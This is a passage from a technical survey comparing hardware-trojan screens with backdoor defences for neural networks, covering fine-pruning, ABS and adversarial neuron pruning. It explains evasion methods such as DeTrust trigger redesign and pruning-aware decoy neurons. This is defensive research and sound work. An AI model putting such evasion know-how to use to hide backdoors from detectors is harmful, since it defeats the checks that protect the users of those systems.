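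### The first trojans to pass UCI

UCI assumes that a trojan which stays inactive during testing leaves at least one pair of signals that never differ. Sturton and colleagues, including two of UCI's inventors, Hicks and Samuel King, showed in *Defeating UCI* (2011) that this is false. They used a program to search small circuits for ones with hidden behaviour but no such pair, and found 2,317, which computed 75 different functions. These circuits pass UCI even if the test suite contains every input except those that activate the trigger.

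The researchers built one of them into the Leon3 processor, where it gave an ordinary program full control of the system, and UCI didn't flag it. They also considered several repairs to UCI, such as breaking the design down into simpler gates or looking for logic that a single gate could replace. Trojans from the same search, or simple variations on them, passed each repaired version.

Their analysis also showed that a more thorough test suite makes a trojan easier to hide from UCI, because a new test can only remove pairs from the list of suspects. Additional tests reduced the list for Leon3 from about 100 pairs to about 40 by removing harmless pairs, but such tests can also clear a malicious pair. More tests do increase the chance of activating the trojan directly, but an attacker can make this chance negligible by choosing a longer trigger.

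Sturton and colleagues offered no replacement for UCI, but they advised designers of new screens to state which class of trojans their screen covers and justify why that class is large enough. They also suggested formal verification, a mathematical proof that a circuit meets its specification, for small parts that are critical to security. Verifying only the logic that grants supervisor privileges would have exposed their own trojan.

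### DeTrust

VeriTrust was partly a response to this work, since it doesn't depend on how the attacker arranges the gates. About a year later, three of its five authors broke its guarantee with *DeTrust*, a method for redesigning a trojan's trigger so that the trojan passes both VeriTrust and FANCI.

Both screens analyse one block of logic at a time, from one set of registers to the next, and rely on the trigger looking unusual within a block. Zhang and colleagues built trojans whose triggers looked normal within each block. The complete trigger was as rare as before, but within any single block its inputs had about as much influence as normal inputs, which defeated FANCI, and were no longer redundant, which defeated VeriTrust.

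To test FANCI, the researchers put one such trojan in each of five circuits. At the suggested threshold of 0.001, FANCI flagged none of them, because the trojans' signals scored around 0.1. The researchers then raised the threshold only as far as FANCI needed to flag each trojan.

| Circuit | Gates | Trojan's share of gates | Harmless signals flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| s15850 | 10,369 | 1.43% | 34.8% |
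| s38417 | 24,370 | 0.61% | 34.2% |
| s38584 | 21,066 | 0.70% | 30.8% |
| wb_conmax | 75,352 | 0.24% | 40.1% |
| OpenRISC | 143,172 | 0.13% | 44.1% |

An engineer would have to check nearly half of the OpenRISC processor's signals to find a trojan of 184 gates.

Zhang and colleagues adapted ten known trojans, seven of them from Trust-Hub, to evade the screens that rely on tests. They used five of OpenRISC's 17 tests while building the trojans and kept the other 12 for the evaluation. Those 12 tests activated none of the trojans, and after all 12 had run, neither UCI nor VeriTrust flagged any part of them. When only a few tests had run, UCI and VeriTrust flagged some parts of the trojans, but these were hidden among far more pieces of harmless logic that were also flagged.

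A defender can make the trigger visible again by analysing several blocks together, as if the registers between them were plain wires. In one example, the control value of each trigger input falls to about 2⁻⁶³. But the defender doesn't know how many blocks the trigger spans, and the number of cases to check grows exponentially with the number of blocks. False positives also increase, because normal inputs have less influence over longer distances. In the worst case, the work amounts to verifying every state of the chip.

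Zhang and colleagues therefore proposed applying the extended screens only to critical components, such as a cryptographic module, and to the logic that can affect them. How to identify these parts reliably was still an open question. Ahmed and colleagues developed a method that generates tests for rare branches in a design's source code, and noted that it could also target signals flagged by imperfect screens such as FANCI or VeriTrust.

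### Triggers that mix rare and common nets

Later trojans did not always fit the assumption that a trigger's nets are all rare. In *A Multi-Dimensional Hardware Trojan Design Platform to Enhance Hardware Security* (2024), Das, Hasler and colleagues generated trojans whose triggers combine rarely, moderately and highly active nets. The rare nets keep the trojan inactive most of the time, while the others look like ordinary parts of the circuit.

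They tested these trojans against COTD, a detector that sorts nets into three groups by how hard each net is to set to a given value and how hard it is to observe from the chip's outputs. COTD classifies nets that are easy on both counts as harmless. In seven benchmark circuits, it classified between 50% and 80% of the trojans' nets as harmless and flagged between 13% and 57% of the nets that were harmless.

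In the tests by Das and colleagues, the rare trigger nets ended up in the suspicious groups in all seven circuits. By the rule used in *VeriTrust*, which counts a trojan as detected if any part of it is flagged, COTD detected all seven trojans. These results are less one-sided than the paper's conclusion that detectors which look only for rare nets have almost no chance against such trojans. The common nets hid the extent of the trojan, but an engineer who investigated the right rare net could have followed its connections to the rest. The engineer would first have had to find that net among the false positives, which numbered 123 in the smallest circuit and about 12,000 in the largest.

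### Detectors trained on circuit structure

Researchers can train a model on circuits whose trojans they have already located, instead of choosing one property that a trojan should have. *Explainability Methods for Hardware Trojan Detection* compares three such models on 30 Trust-Hub circuits. Each model receives five numbers that describe a gate's surroundings. One is the number of inputs to the logic gates two levels before it, and the other four are distances to the nearest registers, chip input and chip output. None of them measures how often a signal is active.

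The models had to classify 11,392 gates that the researchers had kept out of training. About one in 158 belonged to a trojan. The reported percentages correspond to these counts:

| Model | Trojan gates found, of 72 | Harmless gates flagged | Share of flagged gates that were malicious |
|---|---|---|---|
| Support vector machine (older method) | 51 | 399 | 11.3% |
| XGBoost | 50 | 54 | 48.1% |
| Random forest | 38 | 27 | 58.5% |

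XGBoost and random forests both combine many decision trees. XGBoost found almost as many trojan gates as the older random forest method, with about one-seventh of the false alarms. It would probably do worse on an unfamiliar chip, because the researchers split the data randomly into training and test sets, so the model had probably trained on other gates from the circuits it was tested on.

SALTY, a 2025 detector by Mahfuz and colleagues, was tested more strictly, on circuit families absent from its training data. It uses 125 features and a graph neural network, which learns from the connections between gates. *Explainability Methods* cites SALTY as finding 98.47% of trojan gates and correctly clearing 98.14% of harmless ones. Even at this accuracy, most alarms are false if trojans are scarce. With 157 harmless gates for each malicious one, only about a quarter of the gates it flagged would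 belong to a trojan.

HT-Pred, by Rathor and Rastogi, avoids this problem by classifying each circuit as a whole. It correctly classified 98.95% of circuits in a collection where about half contained a trojan, but it doesn't show where in a circuit the trojan is.

A trained model also depends on its examples. An earlier detector scored nets on properties of Trust-Hub trojans, and Ahmed and colleagues had already criticised it as too specific to that collection. The same concern applies to models trained on Trust-Hub, which may miss a trojan if an attacker builds it differently from the way the collection's contributors built theirs.

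### When the attacker can run the screen

An attacker who knows a screen and its threshold can check whether a trojan passes before delivering the design. This is easy with FANCI, as Zhang and colleagues noted, because its score depends only on the design. UCI and VeriTrust also depend on the defender's tests, which the attacker may not fully know. In the *DeTrust* experiments, that uncertainty gave no protection, since the trojans also passed the 12 tests that their designers had set aside.

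Keeping the threshold secret would help only if trojans and normal logic still scored differently. Once the trojan's signals score like ordinary ones, any threshold that catches them also flags a large share of harmless signals, as when FANCI flagged 31% to 44% of them.

Waksman and colleagues had hoped that an attacker could not evade both FANCI and ordinary testing, because a trigger with more influence on the circuit should fire more often and so be exposed by tests. But FANCI measures influence within a single block, not how rarely the whole trigger fires, and *DeTrust* changed that influence while keeping the trigger just as rare. A known threshold gives little protection when an attacker can change the score without changing the hidden behaviour. Any search for quiet neurons may have the same weakness, and attackers have since adapted neural backdoors to defences that remove such neurons.

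## Fine-pruning: removing the neurons that stay quiet on clean inputs

The search for backdoors in quiet neurons goes back to *BadNets*, which reported neurons that were active only when the trigger was present. A year later, Liu and colleagues turned this observation into a defence in *Fine-Pruning*. The defender removes the neurons that stay quiet on clean inputs, then trains the remaining network a little further.

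### Neurons that respond only to the trigger

Both papers use convolutional networks. A convolutional layer moves a small set of weights, called a filter, across the image and computes one activation at each position. The resulting map of activations, called a channel, shows where the filter's pattern occurs and how strongly. Filters in later layers take earlier channels as input, so they can respond to larger and more complex patterns. When Liu and colleagues prune a neuron in a convolutional layer, they remove one whole channel.

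Gu and colleagues began with a network that classifies handwritten digits. The trigger was a bright pixel or a small bright pattern in a corner that was dark in the clean images. In one version, the trigger made the network classify each digit as the next one up. That network misclassified 0.48% of clean digits, compared with 0.50% for a network trained without the attack, and gave the attacker's answer on more than 99% of triggered digits. Some filters in the first layer appeared to be dedicated to recognising the trigger.

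The traffic-sign network had the harder task of finding signs in photographs from a car-mounted camera and sorting them into stop signs, speed limits and warnings. The trigger was a sticker about the size of a Post-it note. In one attack, the network classified 90.3% of stop signs with a yellow square as speed limits, while its accuracy on clean signs was 89.3%, against 90.0% for a network trained without the backdoor. The researchers also put a real yellow Post-it note on a stop sign near their office, and the network classified the photograph as a speed limit with 95% confidence. In another attack, the sticker was meant to cause any wrong classification rather than a specific one. That network correctly classified 86.4% of clean signs and 1.3% of signs with the sticker.

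The first layer of the traffic-sign networks had no visible filters for the sticker. Gu and colleagues suggested that the networks might detect it over several layers, because signs and stickers appeared at many sizes and angles. In the network whose backdoor could produce any wrong answer, they averaged the activation of each neuron in the last convolutional layer over clean images and over images with the sticker. Three groups of neurons were active only with the sticker. The sticker didn't change the activations of the other neurons. Because these are averages, they don't rule out some activity in the three groups on a few clean images.

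The same neurons still responded to the sticker after retraining on clean Swedish signs. This was expected, because the researchers retrained only the final layers and left the convolutional layers unchanged. More importantly, these neurons still did harm. The sticker lowered the retrained network's accuracy from 74.9% to 61.6%, while the accuracy of a similarly retrained network without the backdoor fell only from 72.7% to 70.2%.

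Gu and colleagues also made a version in which the three groups responded more strongly. After retraining, it was right on 68.3% of clean signs and 45.1% of signs with the sticker, about 25 points less than the honest network. The 25% drop in the paper's summary appears to refer to this version. The stronger response did more damage, which is good evidence that these neurons helped cause the misbehaviour. The researchers suggested that a defender might be able to find parts of a network that are never active during validation and inspect what they do.

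### Removing the quietest neurons first

A backdoored network still performs well on clean inputs, so Liu and colleagues concluded that it must have neurons it doesn't need for those inputs, and that the backdoor uses some of them. They repeated the comparison of average activations on a face-recognition network and a speech-recognition network, and again found neurons that were dormant on clean inputs and active when the trigger was present.

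The pruning defence requires only the network and some clean validation inputs. The defender runs these inputs through the network, records the average activation of each neuron in a layer, and ranks the neurons from quietest to busiest. The defender then removes neurons one at a time, starting with the quietest, and measures accuracy after each removal, stopping when it falls below a limit chosen in advance. This is activation-frequency screening in which the defender removes quiet neurons without investigating what they do.

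A layer of ten neurons could, for example, have these activations:

| Neurons, in order of removal | Average on clean inputs | Average on triggered inputs | Effect of removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 6 | 0 | 0 | None |
| 7 and 8 | 0.01 | 4 | Attack success falls |
| 9 and 10 | 2.5 | 2.5 | Clean accuracy falls |

Liu and colleagues observed roughly these three phases in real networks. Pruning first removes neurons that neither clean nor triggered inputs activate, which affects neither accuracy nor the backdoor. It then removes neurons that only the trigger activates, and the backdoor stops working. Finally, it removes neurons that the network needs for clean inputs, so accuracy drops and the defender stops pruning.

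The defender can't tell the first two phases apart, because clean accuracy stays about the same in both and measuring attack success requires the trigger. The defender therefore has to keep pruning until clean accuracy falls, and accept some loss, to be reasonably sure of having removed the backdoor neurons.

### Results on faces, speech and traffic signs

Liu and colleagues tested pruning on their own reproductions of three published attacks. They stopped once clean accuracy had fallen by more than 4%.

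| | Faces | Speech | Traffic signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Identify one of 1,283 people | Recognise a spoken digit | Distinguish stop signs, speed limits and warnings |
| Trigger | A particular pair of sunglasses | A noise pattern | A Post-it note |
| Hidden behaviour | Identify the wearer as a chosen person | Output the next digit | Output any wrong class |
| Attack success before pruning | 99% | 77% | 98% |
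| Attack success after pruning | 0% | 13% | 35% |

In all three networks, attack success fell sharply once pruning had removed 68% to 82% of the layer's neurons, depending on the network. Clean accuracy was still close to its original value at that point, so the backdoor and the ordinary task depended on largely separate neurons.

The researchers pruned only the last convolutional layer of each network. Later layers represent the features from earlier layers more sparsely, so removing a neuron there has a larger effect on the network's behaviour. The results therefore don't show how easy it would be to find a backdoor by recording activity in the earlier layers.

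### How many of the removed neurons were harmless

The pruned layer had 256 neurons in both the speech and traffic-sign networks, so a share of 68% to 82% is between 174 and 210 neurons. Liu and colleagues don't report how many of these belonged to the backdoor, but most can't have been essential to it, because attack success stayed high as they were removed. Many were inactive with and without the trigger. A defender who examined the neurons one by one, starting with the quietest, would have gone through most of the layer before reaching any that were essential to the backdoor.

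Networks without backdoors also have many quiet neurons. In *Network Trimming*, a paper on making networks smaller, Hu, Peng and colleagues (2016) measured how often each neuron's output was zero. In VGG-16, a widely used image classifier, the outputs of the last convolutional layer were zero 93% of the time on average over 50,000 images. Across the whole network, 631 neurons were zero more than 90% of the time. These figures count every position in every image, so a neuron that detects a small object in each photograph could still be zero more than 90% of the time. They therefore overstate how many neurons never respond to a clean image.

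Even so, the network could do without many of them. Hu and colleagues removed 122 of the 512 neurons in that layer and 2,583 of the 4,096 in the layer after it, retraining the network after each round of removals. The smaller network labelled 70.4% of images correctly, compared with 68.4% for the original.

Training a smaller network from the start doesn't necessarily eliminate quiet neurons. In a digit-reading network, 33 of the 500 neurons in one layer output zero more than 90% of the time. When the researchers trained a version with only 303 neurons in that layer from scratch, it still had 32 such neurons. Ordinary training can evidently produce quiet neurons without an attacker or much spare capacity.

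Quiet neurons make up an even larger share of these networks than rare nets do of MERO's test circuits, so quietness is even weaker evidence that a particular neuron is malicious. Pruning can still work because the defender can remove a large group of neurons without identifying the malicious ones, as long as the group includes them and the network can process clean inputs without the others.

### Backdoors that share neurons with the ordinary task

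Liu and colleagues then considered an attacker who knows about the defence. In their pruning-aware attack, the ordinary task and the backdoor depend on the same small set of neurons. The other neurons in the layer are decoys that stay dormant on clean inputs, so the defender removes them first and leaves the backdoor intact.

The decoys don't look suspicious by themselves, because they would also be dormant and have the same weights in an honestly trained network. In the face-recognition network, about 84% of the neurons in the last convolutional layer were dormant both with and without the trigger, and the remaining 16% accounted for all the activity. The shared neurons made up about 15% of the layer in the speech network and 3% in the traffic-sign network, which would be about 38 and eight neurons in a layer of 256.

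The attacker gave up little by concentrating the backdoor this way. Before pruning, the attack succeeded about as often as the original on faces and speech, and 90% of the time instead of 99% on traffic signs. Clean accuracy was at most 0.4 points lower on faces and speech, but on traffic signs it was 82.0% instead of 84.9%, which a user with a strict accuracy requirement might notice.

Pruning was almost useless against these networks. On faces, clean accuracy fell below 23% before attack success dropped. On speech, the two declined together, and reducing attack success to 13% lowered clean accuracy by 55%, compared with 4% for the original attack. On traffic signs, attack success remained high as clean accuracy fell. Like the redesigned trojans in *DeTrust*, this attack changes the property the defender measures while preserving the hidden behaviour.

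Backdoors can also share neurons with the ordinary task when nobody has built decoys. Veldanda and Garg (2020) found this in *On Evaluating Neural Network Backdoor Defenses*, using the same sunglasses trigger under different training settings. *Temporal Poisoning* (2026) reports it for networks whose neurons communicate in pulses.

A backdoor can also use a neuron that is active on clean inputs, by depending on how strongly the neuron is active. Liu and colleagues point out that this is possible because a ReLU neuron's output has no upper limit. For example, a stop sign could again score 6 for "stop" and 2 for "speed limit", and a neuron could add its output to the "speed limit" score. If this output is between 0 and 3 on clean images, "speed limit" reaches at most 5 and the network answers "stop". If the sticker raises the output to 7, "speed limit" reaches 9 and the network answers "speed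 limit".

They also suggest that a backdoor could work by suppressing neurons that clean inputs activate. Suppose a single neuron contributes 5 of the 6 points for "stop". If the sticker reduces this neuron's output to zero, "stop" falls to 1 and "speed limit" wins with 2. The neuron would have one of the highest average activations in the layer on clean images, so it would be one of the last neurons the defender removes.

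### Why fine-tuning leaves dormant neurons unchanged

A defender with more computing power can fine-tune the network on clean data. Fine-tuning starts from the weights that the attacker supplied and adjusts them in small steps. Each step changes a weight in proportion to its gradient, which measures how much a small change in that weight would change the network's error. For a neuron that receives the input xᵢ through the weight wᵢ, and whose weighted sum including the bias is z, the gradient is:

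gradient of wᵢ = (effect of the neuron's output on the error) × φ′(z) × xᵢ

Here φ′(z) is the slope of the activation function. For a ReLU, the slope is 1 when z is positive and 0 when z is negative. If z is negative on every clean input, the gradient is always zero, and fine-tuning leaves the neuron's incoming weights and bias unchanged. Its outgoing weights don't change either, because their gradients are proportional to the neuron's output, which is zero.

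The neuron that detected the yellow sticker in the earlier traffic-sign example had a negative sum on every clean image. If its sum is also negative on every image in the defender's clean dataset, the sticker can still activate the neuron as strongly after fine-tuning as before.

Liu and colleagues used this argument to explain why fine-tuning alone is an unreliable defence. In their experiments, fine-tuning reduced attack success from 99.1% to 92.1% on traffic signs and from 77% to 43.5% on speech. But on faces it reduced attack success from 100% to 0%, even though they used the face-recognition network to illustrate neurons that only the trigger activates.

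The argument doesn't rule this out, since it applies only to the weights directly connected to a dormant neuron. Fine-tuning can still change the earlier layers that supply the neuron's inputs, so that the sticker no longer produces the same signal. It can also increase the scores for the correct class until the neuron's contribution no longer determines the answer. If the neuron is slightly active on some clean inputs, fine-tuning can change its own weights too. The paper gives no measurements showing which of these happened in the face-recognition network.

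Later measurements suggest another reason why fine-tuning fails. In *Enhancing Fine-Tuning Based Backdoor Defense with Sharpness-Aware Minimization*, Zhu, Wei and colleagues (2023) studied a classifier whose trigger was an image blended into the whole picture. Fine-tuning on 5% of the clean training data reduced attack success only from 97.7% to 82.2%. They then examined all 512 neurons in the last convolutional layer and found that the gradients were small throughout, and not noticeably smaller for neurons that responded strongly to the trigger. Zhu and colleagues argue that because the network already classified clean images well, fine-tuning had little error left to correct and barely changed any of the neurons.

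In *Gradient Norm-based Fine-Tuning for Backdoor Defense in Automatic Speech Recognition*, Zhou, Lin and Liu (2025) removed neurons one at a time and measured the effect on clean and triggered inputs to find which neurons contributed to the backdoor. On most clean inputs, these neurons had larger gradients than neurons that served only the ordinary task. This is the opposite of what the 2018 argument implies, since a dormant ReLU neuron would have had no gradient. The argument is sound for neurons that are dormant, but not every backdoor depends on such neurons.

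### Pruning followed by fine-tuning

Fine-pruning combines the two defences by first pruning the network and then fine-tuning what remains on clean data. Against the original attack, pruning removes the dormant neurons that fine-tuning can't change, and fine-tuning restores any accuracy lost to pruning. Against the pruning-aware attack, pruning removes only decoy neurons, but the backdoor shares its neurons with the ordinary task. Clean inputs activate those neurons, so fine-tuning changes their weights.

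Liu and colleagues compared both attacks with fine-tuning alone and with fine-pruning. Each cell gives clean accuracy first and attack success second.

| Network | Attack | No defence | Fine-tuning | Fine-pruning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faces | Original | 97.8% / 100% | 97.8% / 0% | 97.8% / 0% |
| Faces | Pruning-aware | 97.4% / 99.8% | 97.8% / 0% | 97.7% / 0% |
| Speech | Original | 99.0% / 77.0% | 99.0% / 43.5% | 98.8% / 2.0% |
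| Speech | Pruning-aware | 98.8% / 78.0% | 98.8% / 52.0% | 98.6% / 0% |
| Traffic signs | Original | 84.9% / 99.1% | 85.7% / 92.1% | 87.3% / 28.8% |
| Traffic signs | Pruning-aware | 82.0% / 89.9% | 87.2% / 41.9% | 87.4% / 36.6% |

Pruning made the largest difference for the original attack on traffic signs, where the attack success rate was 28.8% with pruning and 92.1% without. It made no difference on faces, since fine-tuning alone removed the backdoor.

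The speech results fit the explanation less well. Fine-tuning alone left attack success at 52%, while fine-pruning reduced it to zero. If pruning had removed only decoys from the pruning-aware network, fine-tuning alone should have worked about as well as fine-pruning, because the shared neurons were active in both cases. Pruning may also have removed some of the shared neurons, and fine-tuning may then have repaired the loss of accuracy.

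The attack success rate of 28.8% on traffic signs counts every wrong answer as a success. The defended network classified about 62% of signs with the sticker correctly, up from less than 1% before the defence. Some of the remaining errors may be unrelated to the backdoor. In *BadNets*, a yellow sticker reduced the accuracy of a traffic-sign network with no backdoor from 90% to 82%, which would count as an attack success rate of about 9%.

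Fine-pruning lowered clean accuracy by at most 0.2 points in these six tests, and accuracy on traffic signs improved. The loss depends heavily on how much clean data the defender has. *TARE* (Xu, Xu and Zhu, 2026) applied fine-pruning to image classifiers without a working backdoor, to measure the loss when there is nothing to remove. Accuracy fell by 3.8 points with 1% of the clean data and by 0.3 points with all of it. A buyer who fine-prunes every downloaded network as a precaution would lose accuracy each time, usually with no backdoor to remove.

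### Choosing a defence before knowing the attack

The defender has to choose a defence without knowing which attack the network contains. Liu and colleagues treated this as a game in which the defender's score is clean accuracy minus attack success, and the attacker gains whatever the defender loses. A perfect result for the defender would be 1. For the speech network, the scores were:

| Defence | Original attack | Pruning-aware attack |
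|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 0.555 | 0.468 |
| Fine-pruning | 0.968 | 0.986 |

Fine-pruning gives the defender a higher score against either attack, so the defender should choose it whichever one the attacker uses. The same is true for traffic signs. On faces, the two defences' scores differ by at most 0.001.

Liu and colleagues also argue that a defender can't rely on fine-tuning alone, because an attacker who expects it would do best to use the original attack. This holds for traffic signs, where the original attack kept a success rate of 92.1% after fine-tuning, compared with 41.9% for the pruning-aware attack. On speech, however, the pruning-aware attack works better against fine-tuning, reducing the defender's score to 0.468. This doesn't weaken the case for fine-pruning, whose scores are far higher in both columns.

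Neither attack was designed to survive fine-pruning itself, though Liu and colleagues acknowledged that such an attack might exist. Fine-tuning starts from weights the attacker chose and tends to settle at nearby weights where no small change would reduce the error on clean data. If the backdoor still works there, further training on clean data does not push the weights away. Even when clean inputs activate the backdoor's neurons, the resulting changes serve to improve accuracy on clean data and need not remove the response to the trigger.

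They suggested adding random noise to the weights before fine-tuning. With a lot of noise, the defender would in effect be training a new network from a random start, and the backdoor would be gone. Less noise might also remove it, but how much was needed was an open question, and more noise means more training to recover the lost accuracy.

### Cheap retraining

Given earlier work on software and hardware, Liu and colleagues found it surprising that a defender could remove a backdoor automatically. In 2018, replacing a suspect function in a conventional program required a person with the expertise to rewrite it. Repairing a neural network doesn't require that expertise once somebody has fixed its architecture and collected the data. Fine-tuning their networks took minutes on high-end graphics processors, whereas training AlexNet, the architecture of the speech network, from scratch can take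 days.

Easy retraining also makes false alarms less of a problem, so a measure that is too imprecise to identify a backdoor can still be good enough to remove one. In the *DeTrust* experiments, an engineer would have had to check every harmless signal that FANCI flagged. Fine-pruning can discard more than two-thirds of a layer's neurons without any checks, because most of the removed neurons were idle and further training can repair much of the remaining damage.

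The 2018 experiments used only convolutional networks with ReLUs, and Liu and colleagues cautioned that the defence might not work on other architectures. *Countering Backdoor Attacks in Image Recognition* (Dunnett, Arablouei and colleagues, 2024) tested newer pruning methods that choose neurons by other criteria, and none of them improved on fine-pruning's median results. Fine-pruning's success still depends on the attack. In Xu and colleagues' experiments, it removed a BadNets backdoor in all 11 runs, but on four other attacks, fine-pruning and two related defences together succeeded in only one of 69 attempts.

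## Defences that stimulate or disturb neurons instead of counting how often they fire

Fine-pruning ranks neurons by their activity on clean inputs, so it can miss a backdoor that uses busy neurons, and it can't distinguish a backdoor neuron from one that is merely idle. From 2019 onwards, researchers looked for backdoors by forcing neurons to unusual values, making small changes to their weights, comparing the neurons' behaviour with statistics left over from training, or examining the weights alone.

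### Forcing single neurons to high values

*ABS* (Liu, Lee and colleagues, 2019) aims to determine whether a neural network contains a backdoor by stimulating its neurons and watching the response, using as few as one clean image for each label. The name stands for Artificial Brain Stimulation, after the electrical stimulation that physiologists have used to study the brain since the 19th century.

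ABS runs a clean image through the network and records the activations. It then varies the activation *x* of one neuron, holds the others in its layer at their recorded values, and recalculates the network's output. This gives a curve Z_t(x) for each label *t*, showing how that label's score depends on the neuron. In the paper's illustration, a neuron has an activation of 20 on a clean picture of an aeroplane and 70 when the trigger is present. As *x* approaches 70, the score for "car" rises from 0.1 to 1.2 and the network classifies the picture as a car. The defender can find this peak without the trigger because ABS sets the activation directly.

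In a network of ReLUs, every curve consists of straight segments. Their number can grow as fast as Nᵏ if *k* layers of *N* neurons follow, so ABS samples points on the curve and adds more where it bends. It then summarises each neuron with two quantities:

lift of label t = smallest value of (peak of Z_t − Z_t at the recorded activation) over all clean images with other labels

score of the neuron = largest lift − second-largest lift

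ABS takes the smallest value because a trigger should work on any image, while an ordinary feature may raise a label's score on only some. The subtraction removes neurons that raise the scores of several labels at once, since these neurons usually represent a feature the labels share.

The neuron that detected the yellow sticker in the earlier traffic-sign example would score highly, because forcing it to 2.3 on a clean stop sign raises the "speed limit" output from 2 to 11.2. But a harmless neuron that recognises the printed number on a speed-limit sign could have the same effect, so a high score isn't enough to identify a backdoor. For each of the ten highest-scoring neurons, ABS therefore searches for an image pattern that drives the neuron to the suspicious value and leaves its neighbours almost unchanged. Such a pattern tends to exist for a backdoor neuron, which has to respond to the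 trigger whatever else is in the picture. Ordinary neurons are hard to activate alone because they respond to overlapping features.

If ABS finds a pattern, it adds the pattern to other clean images and measures how many the network then assigns to the suspected label. Liu, Lee and colleagues tried this on 177 backdoored and 144 clean networks. For nearly every type of backdoored network, the patterns redirected at least 90% of images. The lowest figure was 77%, for a detector of traffic signs in street photographs. For clean detectors of this kind, the highest figure was 5%.

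Two of 20 clean networks with the same architecture came much closer to the backdoored ones, reaching 80% on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes. The reconstructed patterns looked like antlers and made the networks classify images as deer. Most deer in the collection have antlers, so these networks had learned a natural trojan of the kind the TrojAI teams later described.

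A defender who examines neurons needs far less data. Neural Cleanse, an earlier detector, searches for a small trigger for each label without looking at individual neurons. With one image per label, it detected between 7% and 27% of the CIFAR-10 networks with triggers added to the pixels, depending on the architecture. Even with all 50,000 training images, it detected only 60% to 73%. The drawback of ABS is its computing time, which ranged from about two minutes for a small network to five hours for a large face-recognition network.

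Liu, Lee and colleagues also scanned 30 networks from a public repository, 15 that estimated a person's age and 15 that estimated gender. One pattern made an age network place 88% of test faces in the 25–32 group, while the figures for the other 14 age networks were between 11% and 57%. The researchers called the network suspicious, or at least faulty. Nobody knew whether anyone had tampered with it, and the antler example shows that a network can acquire such a weakness by accident.

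### Single neurons and combinations

ABS is the closest of these methods to MERO, which drives a chip's rare nets to their rare values. MERO has to find an input pattern that sets a net, because it can only control the chip's inputs, whereas ABS sets a neuron's value directly and looks for an input afterwards. ABS also tries every neuron, so it doesn't need a list of rare ones or a threshold for rarity.

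MERO tries to put several rare nets at their rare values at the same time, whereas ABS forces neurons one at a time. A test that forced each net in turn would miss a chip trojan whose trigger needs all four of its nets at once. ABS has the same limitation because it assumes that one neuron is enough to raise the target label's score. Liu, Lee and colleagues acknowledged that a more sophisticated backdoor might need several neurons to act together. ABS can stimulate groups of neurons, but a network with 5,000 neurons has about 12.5 million pairs to test.

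They tested this assumption with three attacks designed to evade ABS by spreading the backdoor over several neurons. One trained the network to make activations within a layer more alike, and the other two reduced the difference that the trigger made to activations. ABS still detected every network, but it had to examine the 40 highest-scoring neurons instead of ten. They stopped strengthening an attack once it reduced clean accuracy by more than 3%, so an attacker willing to accept a larger loss might have done better.

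ABS also assumes that the trigger works on images of any class. If it works only on stop signs, other images may show no lift, and ABS would then miss the backdoor because it uses the smallest lift across images. ABS can also miss a sticker that works by switching off a neuron that supports "stop". ABS tries low values for each neuron as well as high ones, but it looks for a rise in the target label's score, and here the score for "speed limit" doesn't change.

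Software testers have a measure that resembles MERO's goal of activating every rare net. Pei, Cao and colleagues introduced it in *DeepXplore* (2017) and called it neuron coverage:

neuron coverage = neurons whose output exceeds a threshold on at least one test input / all neurons

With a threshold of zero, the sticker-detecting neuron remains uncovered until a test image contains something close to the sticker. *DeepXplore* generates images that activate uncovered neurons and make several networks for the same task disagree. A disagreement means that at least one network is wrong, so the other networks partly replace the golden version that a chip tester would use. This search found thousands of mistakes in networks for tasks such as driving and malware detection.

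The disagreements may have exposed those mistakes without much help from coverage. *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?* (Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues, 2020) examined coverage more directly by rewarding a test generator for raising it. The resulting tests found fewer defects, looked less natural and pushed the networks towards a narrower set of answers. These defects were misclassified images, not backdoors, so coverage might still draw attention to a dormant backdoor neuron. But a test set can cover every neuron without activating a particular group together, and one weak activation counts as much as the strong one a backdoor may require.

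### Perturbing weights to expose sensitive neurons

Adversarial Neuron Pruning changes the neurons' weights instead of their activations. In 2021, Wu and Wang, in *Adversarial Neuron Pruning Purifies Backdoored Deep Models*, multiplied each neuron's incoming weights and bias by numbers close to 1:

output = φ((1 + δ)(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + …) + (1 + ξ)b)

An optimisation procedure chooses each neuron's δ and ξ, both between −ε and ε, to maximise the network's error on clean images. Wu and Wang did this to one clean and two backdoored networks. For the same ε, the backdoored networks made more errors, and most of their wrong answers were the attacker's target label, although none of the images contained a trigger.

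Their explanation starts from dormant neurons. A neuron that normally outputs almost nothing on clean images can become active if its weights grow or its negative bias shrinks. The sticker-detecting neuron has weights of 0.5 and 3 and a bias of −1. With δ = 0.4 and ξ = −0.4, its sum changes as follows:

| Clean image | Original sum | Sum after the change |
|---|---|---|
| Stop sign | −0.7 | −0.18 |
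| Very red street scene | −0.5 | 0.1 |
| Stop sign with a yellow leaf on it | −0.1 | 0.66 |

Two of the three images now activate the neuron. In a real network, the procedure also changes the neurons before and after this one, which can strengthen the effect.

To repair a network, the defender gives each neuron a mask *m* between 0 and 1 that scales its incoming weights, and chooses the masks that minimise:

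α × (error with the masks) + (1 − α) × (largest error that any allowed δ and ξ can cause with the masks)

The first term protects accuracy on clean inputs, and the second penalises neurons that can do a lot of damage when changed slightly. The defender then removes all neurons whose mask value has fallen below a threshold (0.2 in most of the experiments) and leaves the others unchanged.

The method needs little data because there are far fewer masks than weights. ResNet-18, the network in the main experiments, has about 11 million weights but only 4,810 neurons. With 500 clean images, or 1% of the CIFAR-10 training set, the method reduced the average success of six attacks from 97.6% to 1.2%, while clean accuracy fell by 1.5 points. Against an attack that blends the trigger into the whole picture, Wu and Wang removed 233 neurons, or about 5%. Fine-pruning had to remove more than two-thirds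 of a layer, so sensitivity identified backdoor neurons much more precisely than low activity did.

The choice of layer mattered too. In a small digit-reading network, removing two neurons from the second layer reduced attack success to 0.43% and left accuracy at 99.0%. Removing 150 neurons from a later layer left attack success at 4.4% and lowered accuracy to 92.5%.

The method relies on backdoor neurons being more sensitive than the rest, and an attacker could undermine it by making that difference smaller. It can also fail without such an attacker if the defender perturbs the network too much. When the perturbation size ε was large, a more thorough search for harmful changes made many ordinary neurons look sensitive. The defence then removed 296 neurons instead of 233, but attack success rose from 0.5% to 31.3%.

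### Traces of the trigger in training statistics

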